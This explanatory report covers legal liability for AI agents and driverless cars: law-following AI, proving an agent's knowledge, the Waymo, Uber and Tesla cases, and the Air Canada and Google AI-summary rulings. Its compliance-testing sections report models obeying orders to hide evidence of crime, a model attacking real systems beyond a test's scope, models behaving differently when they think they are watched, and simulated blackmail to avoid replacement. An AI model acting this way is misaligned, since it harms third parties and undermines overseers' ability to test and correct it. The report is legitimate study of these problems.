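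O'Keefe nevertheless prefers actual duties in some cases, mainly because agents will do things that no human could. They may hold hundreds of conversations at once, erase their own memories or delegate work to copies of themselves. Suppose that 300 copies of one agent, each selling for a different shop, settle on the same price. Imagining a human in the agent's place does not help decide whether this is a conspiracy among 300 sellers or a decision by one. Calling the agent a legal actor does not settle this either, but O'Keefe expects courts to develop better doctrines if they can consider AI systems in their own right.

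He also points out that the test doesn't work for laws written only for AI. If a statute required every agent to disclose that it is an AI, no human could break it, so there would be nothing to compare. This argument is weaker, because a legislature could require the company that deploys the agent to make the agent disclose that it is an AI.

O'Keefe also has a more practical argument, which is that giving AI agents actual duties would remove an obstacle to holding employers vicariously liable for them. Vicarious liability does not cover AI agents today because an entity without duties cannot commit a wrong. O'Keefe accepts that lawmakers could instead extend the as-if-human test to employers, but that would take an extra rule. Either approach requires changing the law, so the choice depends partly on which change legislators would find easier to accept. Many may find it easier to compare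 an agent with an imaginary human than to declare that software has obligations.

Some participants in the Cambridge workshop feared that talk of an AI's duties would draw attention away from its developer. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the agent's duties would add to those of its developers and users, who would have to make sure it follows the law. Other participants thought duties without any rights would be unworkable, because a fair hearing might require giving the agent a lawyer and a right to appeal. The workshop proceedings concede that this "seems correct", though an agent might still need far fewer rights than a legal person has.

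### Working out what an agent knew

Many offences depend on a mental state, so a court or a tester needs some way to decide what an agent knew and intended. Suppose a roofing company tells its agent to sell repairs by email. The agent writes to an elderly homeowner that her roof has failed an inspection and may collapse, and she pays $8,000. No human at the company read the email. In a report in the company's files, the inspector wrote that the roof was sound. A salesman who sent this email would be guilty of fraud if he knew it was false and wrote it to get her money.

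O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court could still find that an AI agent had knowledge and intent. Philosophers often treat an intention as a plan or disposition to bring something about, which a system might have without being conscious. The law also has practical aims, so a court could choose whichever method of finding knowledge and intent protects people best, without deciding what is going on inside the machine. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several methods, which a court could combine.

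The court could start with outward evidence, as it does with people. One possible rule is that an agent knows whatever someone has given it for the task. If the company gave the agent the inspector's report along with the homeowner's address, then under this rule the agent knew that the roof was sound. Its instructions were to sell repairs, which suggests that it wrote the email to get money. The rule is easy to apply but may credit the agent with too much knowledge. If the report was one page among 10,000, a salesman might honestly have missed it, and a court would have to decide whether to allow an agent the same excuse.

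Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. If the agent had written that the roof was sound but that a frightened customer was more likely to pay, that would be close to a confession. A note that the roof had failed the inspection might mean the agent misread the report. But written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so O'Keefe and colleagues advise caution about treating a lack of incriminating reasoning as evidence of innocence. Companies would also have an incentive to train their agents to leave less incriminating records.

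Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, might provide evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. An expert could look for signs that the model represented the roof as sound while writing that it might collapse, which would suggest a lie rather than a mistake. To establish intent, the expert would also have to show that the model treated the homeowner's payment as a reason for writing the email. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that interpretability research will make this possible in the future.

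A court could also consider all the evidence together, as the law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed for companies, which have no minds of their own either. The prosecution might show that the agent sent similar warnings to 40 other homeowners with sound roofs, and that the company had seen earlier exaggerations and done nothing. The defence might show that the developer had trained the model to be honest and that the report was badly worded. The jury would then decide which story was more convincing. Jurors have a lifetime of practice at judging people this way, but their instincts may mislead them about software.

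Finally, lawmakers could drop the mental element. The agent would break the rule if it made a false statement to obtain money, whatever it knew. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest marking the agent's version with an asterisk ("fraud*") to avoid confusion with the human offence. With this rule alone, an agent that had relied on an inspector's mistake would also be in breach. Under a milder version, the agent would break the rule only if a reasonable person with its information and abilities would have expected the harm. If the inspector had wrongly failed the roof, the agent would not have broken the milder rule.

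Dropping the mental element makes more sense when designing an agent than when assigning blame. An agent that never makes false statements to get money can't commit fraud, and its developer can aim for that without a theory of machine knowledge. A court deciding whether to punish the roofing company has more reason to ask who knew what.

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, acting for the people who design, deploy and use them. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by replacing its salesmen with software. They would therefore apply objective standards instead of looking for an AI's intentions. Examples are reasonable care, strict liability or a presumption that actors intend the foreseeable results of their actions. Ayres and Balkin also write, in a passage that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, that using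 an AI agent in place of a human one should not generally lower anyone's duty of care.

Under a standard of reasonable care, the homeowner's lawyer would ask whether a careful company would have let an agent send safety warnings that nobody checked. The homeowner could recover her money without anyone examining the model. This seems the better approach to compensation, but it works less well for crime. A salesman who knowingly lied could go to prison, whereas a careless company would usually just pay damages, so the company would still gain something by using an agent instead of a salesman.

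Because the rule against "fraud*" is itself an objective standard, the two camps differ mainly over whether the duty falls on the agent or only on the people behind it. According to the proceedings of the Cambridge workshop, half the participants wanted to find a human's actual state of mind, and half would attribute whatever state best explains the person's behaviour. For AI, most preferred the second approach, though many doubted that AI systems have mental states at all. The European Commission has avoided this problem for manipulation, since its guidelines on banned AI practices cover systems that manipulate people even if no human intended them to.

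### Whether agents obey the law now

Developers already tell their models to obey the law. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says they "must not engage in illegal activity", including by taking illegal actions directly. Anthropic's 2023 constitution told its Claude models to prefer responses less associated with illegal or fraudulent activity. O'Keefe and colleagues take this as a sign that the companies consider law-following AI feasible, but admit it was unclear how well the models complied. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) therefore calls on researchers to measure whether AI systems uphold the law, as well as how well they perform legal tasks.

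Some tests give agents innocent tasks that they could carry out illegally. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) covers six areas of European Union law and finds that giving an agent the text of the relevant regulation helps but does not guarantee compliance. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tests agents against American copyright law and concludes that they tend to prioritize task performance over obeying the law.

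*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for a business. Under identical conditions, their compliance rates with a regulation differed by up to 46 percentage points. Some models treated the regulation as binding however it was worded. Others broke it more readily when the wording did not sound like a command or, like Holmes's bad man, when the penalty was low.

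*I must delete the evidence* (2026) comes closest to directly testing whether AI agents will act as henchmen. In a simulated company, the chief executive told an AI agent to suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime. Each of 16 models faced the scenario ten times, and most usually complied. Amazon's Nova 2 always complied, and Grok-4 did half the time. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused, as did Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Models can therefore refuse such orders, but a buyer who wants a henchman can choose one that complies.

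A newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, later acted against real people without being ordered to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case it attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off, so the result does not show how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

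In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which they replayed the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

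In court, the model's written reasoning could defeat a charge that requires knowledge, because it suggests that the model mistakenly believed its targets were not real. But its answers to the direct question suggest that it knew, or could easily have worked out, that they were real. With a human defendant, an American prosecutor might argue wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the truth. In a separate review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic identified "recklessness" as a recurring problem, defining it as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Recklessness in criminal law also requires awareness of the risk, and the evidence about Mythos 5 conflicts on that point.

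### Which law, and how strictly

An agent that always tried to obey the law would still often have to guess what it requires. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the agent could predict how a court would rule, leaving out improper influences, since an act does not become legal because the agent could bribe the judge. But many rules that bind the executive branch of government rarely come before a court, and those rules matter a great deal for the agents that worry the authors most.

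Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent that follows the letter of the law may look for loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to judge what the law is for, which requires the contested value judgements that law was supposed to replace. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to values chosen by developers because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. Law's advantage is smaller than it first seems if the agent needs values to interpret it, but a court can still correct an agent's reading of a statute, whereas no comparable body can correct its ethics.

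When an agent's user, its servers and the person it affects are in three different countries, the courts of one country cannot settle what the agent should do. One country may require the agent to hand over data that another forbids it to disclose. Requiring agents to obey only the laws against core crimes such as murder and fraud would avoid many of these conflicts, because most countries prohibit those crimes.

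Disputes can also arise within one government. The US president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI agents could refuse to follow the president's reading. If they could not, a president planning a coup might declare it lawful. Giving judges the final word creates a different danger, because one judge's unusual ruling could change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. The article suggests sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

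Some laws are unjust. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a US marshal who refused to help recapture an escaped slave faced a fine, and most people now admire those who resisted that law. An agent that always obeyed the law would have helped recapture escaped slaves. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal acts can be immoral and that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. They would let agents reason about morality as well, and do not claim that law should be the only constraint. But this brings back some of the disagreement about values, because someone must decide when an agent's moral judgment may override a statute.

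An agent can also be too strict. People often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and legislators write some rules expecting officials to enforce them only occasionally. The workshop proceedings cite European data protection law, where automatic enforcement of rarely enforced rules could have effects that nobody intended. In war, a weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target may endanger the soldiers relying on it. An agent might also learn that men commit more violent crime than women and refuse men's requests more often, which could itself be unlawful discrimination.

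O'Keefe and colleagues reply that agents should sometimes be able to take legal risks, at least with less important laws. This is sensible, since a lawyer who refused every doubtful request would be of little use. But allowing some risk makes the official test harder to write, because a regulator would have to decide how much is acceptable and for which laws.

### Obeying only under observation

Hernandez Delgado's most serious doubt is whether anyone could tell if an agent follows the law. She accepts that models refuse most blatantly illegal requests. In one study she cites, researchers gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with violations of the laws of war, and most of the models refused more than 90 percent of them. But a model may behave well because it has recognised a test, which she calls "performative compliance". In experiments she cites, five of 25 models were more willing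 to produce harmful output when they appeared to believe they were in real use than when they appeared to believe they were being evaluated.

An agent that behaves differently after testing is a problem for any attempt to control AI, but it also weakens the claim that law is an easier target than human values. An approval test for a prison agent would not protect prisoners if the agent behaved differently once it was running the prison. Clear instructions may not be enough either. Hernandez Delgado describes experiments by Anthropic in which models in a simulated company blackmailed executives to avoid being replaced. Explicit instructions against such conduct only partly reduced it.

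She does not conclude that lawmakers should wait. The law has never assumed that all citizens will obey it, which is why there are police and courts. She would test agents for legal compliance in varied and adversarial conditions, including long tasks, and check how often they refuse lawful requests. Approval would work like an investment fund's licence: a regulator would keep monitoring the agent and could suspend it or order new tests.

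Such monitoring would reduce one of the benefits that O'Keefe and colleagues expect from law-following AI. They argue that if the state could trust agents to obey the law, it would need fewer investigations and could leave users more privacy. But an agent's records contain its user's messages, purchases and plans, so a regulator who keeps checking the agent would also see much of the user's life.

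## Driverless cars and the law written for drivers

Traffic law has had to deal with machines doing a human's job for longer than most other areas of law. Early on 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, were looking for drunk drivers when a car made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and found nobody inside, because it was a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. Newsday reported that the officers wrote no ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'".

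California law at the time let officers cite only human drivers for moving violations, a police sergeant explained in Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said in a Los Angeles Times report, *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that officers need a licensed person to cite because the citation goes on that person's driving licence.

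This case raised only one of the difficulties with AI agents, which was that there was no defendant. The rule was clear and the car had broken it. Nobody had to prove knowledge or intent, because a driver can be guilty of an illegal U-turn without meaning to make one.

Parking law did not have this gap, because California holds a car's owner liable for parking tickets no matter who parked it. According to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), Waymo's San Francisco tickets since January 2025 came to nearly $1 million in fines. Texas had closed the gap for moving violations too, with a 2017 statute that treated the owner of the driving system as the car's operator under traffic law, but California chose a weaker rule.

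### California's notice of noncompliance

Assembly Bill 1777, which California passed in 2024, created a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue one to the manufacturer of the driving technology. The notice records the alleged violation, the number plate, and when and where it happened. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves it with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company.

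The company then has to forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous, and may lose its permit if it doesn't. But the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) found it unclear how they could check that the company had sent one. With human drivers, the authorities don't rely on the driver to report a speeding ticket.

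After receiving the notice, the DMV reviews the incident and decides what the company must fix. The law specifies no penalty. Under the statute, published in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice does not create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the company may dispute what happened. If violations continue, the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit. A human driver who made the San Bruno U-turn would pay a fine and get a point on their licence, and enough points would lead to suspension.

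California's points system for human drivers would be hard to copy exactly for a driverless fleet. A driver who collects four points in a year generally faces suspension. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, that is one point every 3,000 miles. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. If the DMV had allowed the company four points a year, Waymo would probably have lost its permit very quickly. A limit of one point every 3,000 miles would have allowed it 20,500 points over that distance. Neither limit is sensible, so there was a good reason to design a separate procedure. That doesn't explain why the procedure has no fine, since a fine for each violation works at any scale.

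The DMV's other new powers have mattered more so far. Until April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did either. It did act against Cruise, a rival of Waymo owned by General Motors, after a crash in October 2023. A human hit-and-run driver had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV's action followed claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The crime was the false report, which people at the company made after the crash, and no court had to decide whether the car's driving was criminal.

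Regulators can now limit how many cars a company runs, and where and when. On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three Waymos had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that there were no collisions. The ban will last until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

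The DMV did not need a police notice to do this. Its action resembles a product recall more than a traffic ticket, because it depends much more on whether the software will repeat the mistake than on who is to blame. This is often the better test for a fleet, since every car with the same software may make the same bad turn, while one motorist's bad turn is weak evidence about other motorists.

Fleets can also fail all at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes as many as five Waymos blocking police and ambulances on their way to a shooting in Austin. California has since adopted a law that will let local authorities fine companies up to $10,000 from 2028 when a car obstructs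 emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026).

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to settle the same questions before self-driving cars become common. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which grew out of work by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, requires the government to publish safety principles for these vehicles. The principles must aim for the vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for their use to make roads safer overall.

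The phrase comes from the law for human drivers. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, motorists drive carelessly if their driving falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerously if it falls far below. A court applies that test to a particular piece of driving, such as one overtaking manoeuvre, whereas the 2024 Act uses the careful driver to set a general level of safety that a vehicle must reach before the government authorises it.

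Authorised vehicles must also be able to drive legally, with an acceptably low risk of committing a "traffic infraction", which is roughly something that would be an offence if a human driver had done it. This definition puts the as-if-human test from the debate over law-following AI into statute.

Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally its manufacturer or the developer of its software. This entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If a car keeps running red lights, the regulator can order the company to fix it, fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. Criminal liability mostly applies to people and companies that hide or falsify safety information, as Cruise did.

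Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey. During that part, the Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" and protects them from prosecution for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light while they are reading, they have committed no offence. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and the car can demand that they take over. If they ignore the demand, the protection ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out. Cars that never need a driver will have a licensed operator instead, and everyone on board will be a passenger.

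An older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove negligence or find a defect in the software. A pedestrian hit by a human driver still has to prove negligence, so British law will make compensation easier to get for victims of automated vehicles. This departs from the equal treatment that Britain otherwise relies on heavily, though the manufacturer may pay no more than before if the insurer cannot show that the manufacturer was at fault.

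Much of the 2024 Act depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward permits for small taxi-like and bus-like services to spring 2026 and put the rest of the Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The full authorisation scheme and the user's immunity are due in 2027, so no court has had to decide how the standard of a careful and competent driver applies to a machine.

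### Two crashes with a human at the wheel

The British scheme depends on clearly distinguishing a car that drives itself from one that a person is supposed to watch. In the two best-known American cases, a person was supposed to be watching the car.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was in control, and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. She was looking down, and police said a television show was streaming on her phone.

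Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The investigators spread responsibility more widely than the criminal law did. They gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, even though people are known to lose concentration when a machine does nearly everything. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

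The prosecutor had some reason to charge Vasquez, because her whole job was to watch the road and she could brake. But if a human driver had seen Herzberg for more than five seconds and not braked, the case would have centred on that driver's conduct. The law had no way to treat the same failure by the software as anyone's crime. The British immunity would not have helped Vasquez, because it doesn't cover someone whose task is to monitor the car and intervene.

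A civil court can divide responsibility, as a jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

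Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's speed control. The claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and had not warned them well enough. In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately, and Florida law generally makes a defendant pay only its own share of the compensation.

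Tesla appealed the verdict, and the appeal was still pending in July 2026. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argued that very high awards discourage useful innovation. A limit based only on Tesla's share of the compensation would reduce the total it owes from $243 million to about $170 million, while a limit based on the full $129 million would not change the total.

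The trial was about Tesla's design and warnings, as is normal in product liability, so the jury never had to decide whether Autopilot had driven like a reasonable person. It plainly hadn't, since any competent driver stops at a stop sign. Equal treatment would make that the central question, which would probably be awkward for Tesla, because Autopilot was doing part of McGee's job and did it far worse than an attentive human. Tesla could reply that it never sold Autopilot as a replacement for a driver. British law will give that reply some support, since a system that needs constant watching cannot qualify as self-driving, but it will also restrict marketing that gives buyers the opposite impression.

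### How driverless cars compare with people

Abbott's case for judging safe machines by negligence instead of strict liability depends on the machines being safer than people. According to the California State Assembly's briefing, driverless-car companies reported 927 crashes to the federal regulator in twelve months, and 218 injury crashes and two deaths since 2021. Showing whether the cars are safer would also require an estimate of how many crashes people would have had over the same miles on the same roads.

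The most detailed attempt to supply that comparison is a study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with how often human drivers crash on similar roads in those cities, which they estimated from police and other crash records. Waymo had about 80 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone, 85 percent fewer that caused serious injury and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. By September 2025, Waymo's own count had reached 127 million miles, with about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes.

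Waymo employed the researchers who did the study and supplied the data. Their method is public, and other researchers can check much of it because companies must report crashes to the federal regulator. But the figures for human drivers involve a good deal of judgement, because people often don't report minor crashes to the police and the researchers had to correct for this. The finding on serious injuries depends less on such corrections, but there were few such injuries.

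Insurance records avoid part of this problem. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a baseline of human drivers. Human drivers would have been expected to generate about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over that distance, while Waymo's cars generated 9 and 2. A liability claim usually means that someone thinks the driver was responsible, so counting claims is closer to what a court cares about than counting every collision. The comparison is not fully independent, however, because Waymo helped produce it.

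There is less independent evidence, and it is more mixed. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida matched crashes involving automated vehicles with similar crashes involving human drivers. The automated vehicles did better in most situations but worse at dawn and dusk and when turning. The study had no good measure of how far each kind of vehicle had driven, and many of the automated ones had safety drivers, so it provides little evidence about Waymo's overall crash rate. The results do suggest that machines may have trouble in different situations than people do.

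None of this settles whether driverless cars prevent deaths. About 1.26 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so one would expect only 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles. If deaths are random and independent, the chance of seeing none over *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), where *r* is the death rate per mile. That chance falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*r*, or roughly 240 million miles. Even a fleet that never killed anyone would need to drive that far before its record was convincing evidence that its death rate was below the national average.

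### Which human, and on which roads

Most of these comparisons use an average of all human drivers, including people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Roughly 30 percent of American road deaths happen in crashes involving a drunk driver. A machine can therefore be much safer than the average and still be less safe than a sober, attentive person. Beating the average may be enough for public health, since passengers and pedestrians share the roads with actual drivers, but it doesn't show that a machine meets British law's standard of a careful and competent driver.

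Waymo's researchers have also compared their software with a model of a better-than-average human driver, one who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. They simulated real fatal crashes near Phoenix, putting the model in the position of a driver who had to react to somebody else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5 percent of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75 percent, a much smaller advantage than the software has over the average driver. The sample was small, and no real person is as attentive as the model.

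The same method applies to a single accident. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. If the figures are right, the car reacted better than a reasonable person would have. But a reasonable person might have been driving more slowly to begin with, outside a school at drop-off time. Federal investigators asked whether the car had been cautious enough for the place. A comparison that starts when the child appears leaves that question out, so a lawyer for the child would start the comparison earlier.

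Even careful drivers don't obey every traffic law. Waymos used to be so polite that other drivers found them irritating to follow, but they have become more assertive and now bend some rules, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). A car that drives as people do will collect notices of noncompliance, while one that obeys every rule may hold up traffic. Police officers deal with this by ignoring small violations, but a company has to decide in advance how much its thousands of cars may bend the rules.

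The 56.7 million miles in the Kusano study were on ordinary streets, so its results are weak evidence of safety on freeways. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that in June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area and kept them off freeways until it could update the software. The California ban followed five months later. A company defending its freeway driving would need evidence from freeways rather than its city record.

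Driving into a closed construction zone is a mistake that an attentive person seldom makes. If a Waymo did this and hit a road worker, the company could say, perhaps truthfully, that its cars had spared several other workers whom careless human drivers would have hit. That would be a weak defense to a negligence claim. A surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient can't defend herself by showing that she has fewer accidents than her colleagues. Abbott's scheme would not excuse the company either.

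The cars' average safety record is more useful to a regulator, which has to decide whether allowing them on the road will lead to more injuries or fewer. The regulator can still assess different kinds of driving separately. California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways, where its cars kept making the same mistake, but let it continue carrying passengers on city streets.

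## Air Canada, Google and Workday: companies answering for their software

A good average record doesn't compensate a customer who lost money because of one wrong answer. When software misleads a customer, defames a business or turns down a job applicant, the victim usually sues the company behind it. Some companies have argued that the software was responsible, or that nobody was. Courts have mostly rejected these arguments, though American defamation law is an exception.

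### A chatbot's advice about a refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. A chatbot on the site said that passengers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt paid full price for flights both ways and applied for the reduced rate within a week, but the airline refused.

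According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are his paraphrase, though people often quote them as Air Canada's. He called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it in a few lines, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot.

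Employers are routinely liable for what their staff tell customers, so Air Canada was claiming an immunity for its chatbot that it would not have had for its call centre staff.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which is negligence in giving information. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that an airline owes this duty to its customers, and that customers have no reason to trust one part of its website less than another.

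Rivers said much less about carelessness. Air Canada had not told him how the chatbot worked or what it had done to keep the answers accurate, so he had little evidence except the wrong answer itself. A better-prepared airline might have shown that its chatbot gave one wrong answer in 100,000. Rivers would then have had to decide how accurate a careful airline's chatbot must be, which is the hard question in a negligence case about AI.

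He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The ruling has little formal authority because it came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind courts. Neither side had a lawyer argue its case. In an email to fellow legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

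The Air Canada decision may not even be a step toward liability for AI agents, because the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the decision does not say what kind of software the chatbot was. A court could also treat a system differently if its owner cannot predict its answers. But Rivers held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its website, and that reason applies just as well to a language model.

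### Google's AI summaries in Munich

In January 2026 someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes above the search results, began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. According to the summary, the publisher tricked customers into subscriptions and often changed its name to make itself harder to identify. The summary also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. Its first cited source, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

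The publisher and its subsidiary complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of the accusations or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order was a preliminary injunction, so it did not award compensation.

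German law distinguishes between people who make a false statement and people who only help spread it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had placed search engines in the second group for their ordinary results. Search engines have to act only after someone points out an obvious violation, because they cannot check the whole web and people could hardly use the internet without them. Google argued that its summaries deserved the same protection because they automatically displayed information from other websites.

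The Munich court disagreed and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. They reworded and restructured the material, and above all they contained accusations that none of the linked pages made. Only Google controlled the algorithms, and it could compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. People could find what they needed online without AI summaries. The court added that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers might have no remedy, because they could not sue the linked websites over accusations those sites had never made.

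Google's lawyers also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that whoever makes a statement is not generally excused because others can disprove it. Under German press law, a newspaper can be liable for a misleading headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The court also said the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links. Google can't easily answer this point, since the feature is meant to save people that work.

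In LG München I (2026), the court stated that liability for this kind of order does not depend on fault, so nobody had to prove what Google or its model knew. The court was applying an ordinary rule equally, since a newspaper could face the same order over a reporter's honest mistake. It was less even-handed about opinions, which the German constitution strongly protects. Calling a business dubious is partly an opinion, but the court gave Google's interest less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and not from anyone's conviction.

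The court left open whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. It did say that, after a complaint, Google should not be able to limit itself to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this may matter more to search companies than whose statement the summary was.

Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). A few days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took the opposite view in a case brought by a perfume company, which had sued because a search engine's AI summary mentioned its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The court held that the search engine's operator had no decisive influence on the summary's content and was not presenting it as its own statement, according to The Decoder's *Berlin court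 rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*.

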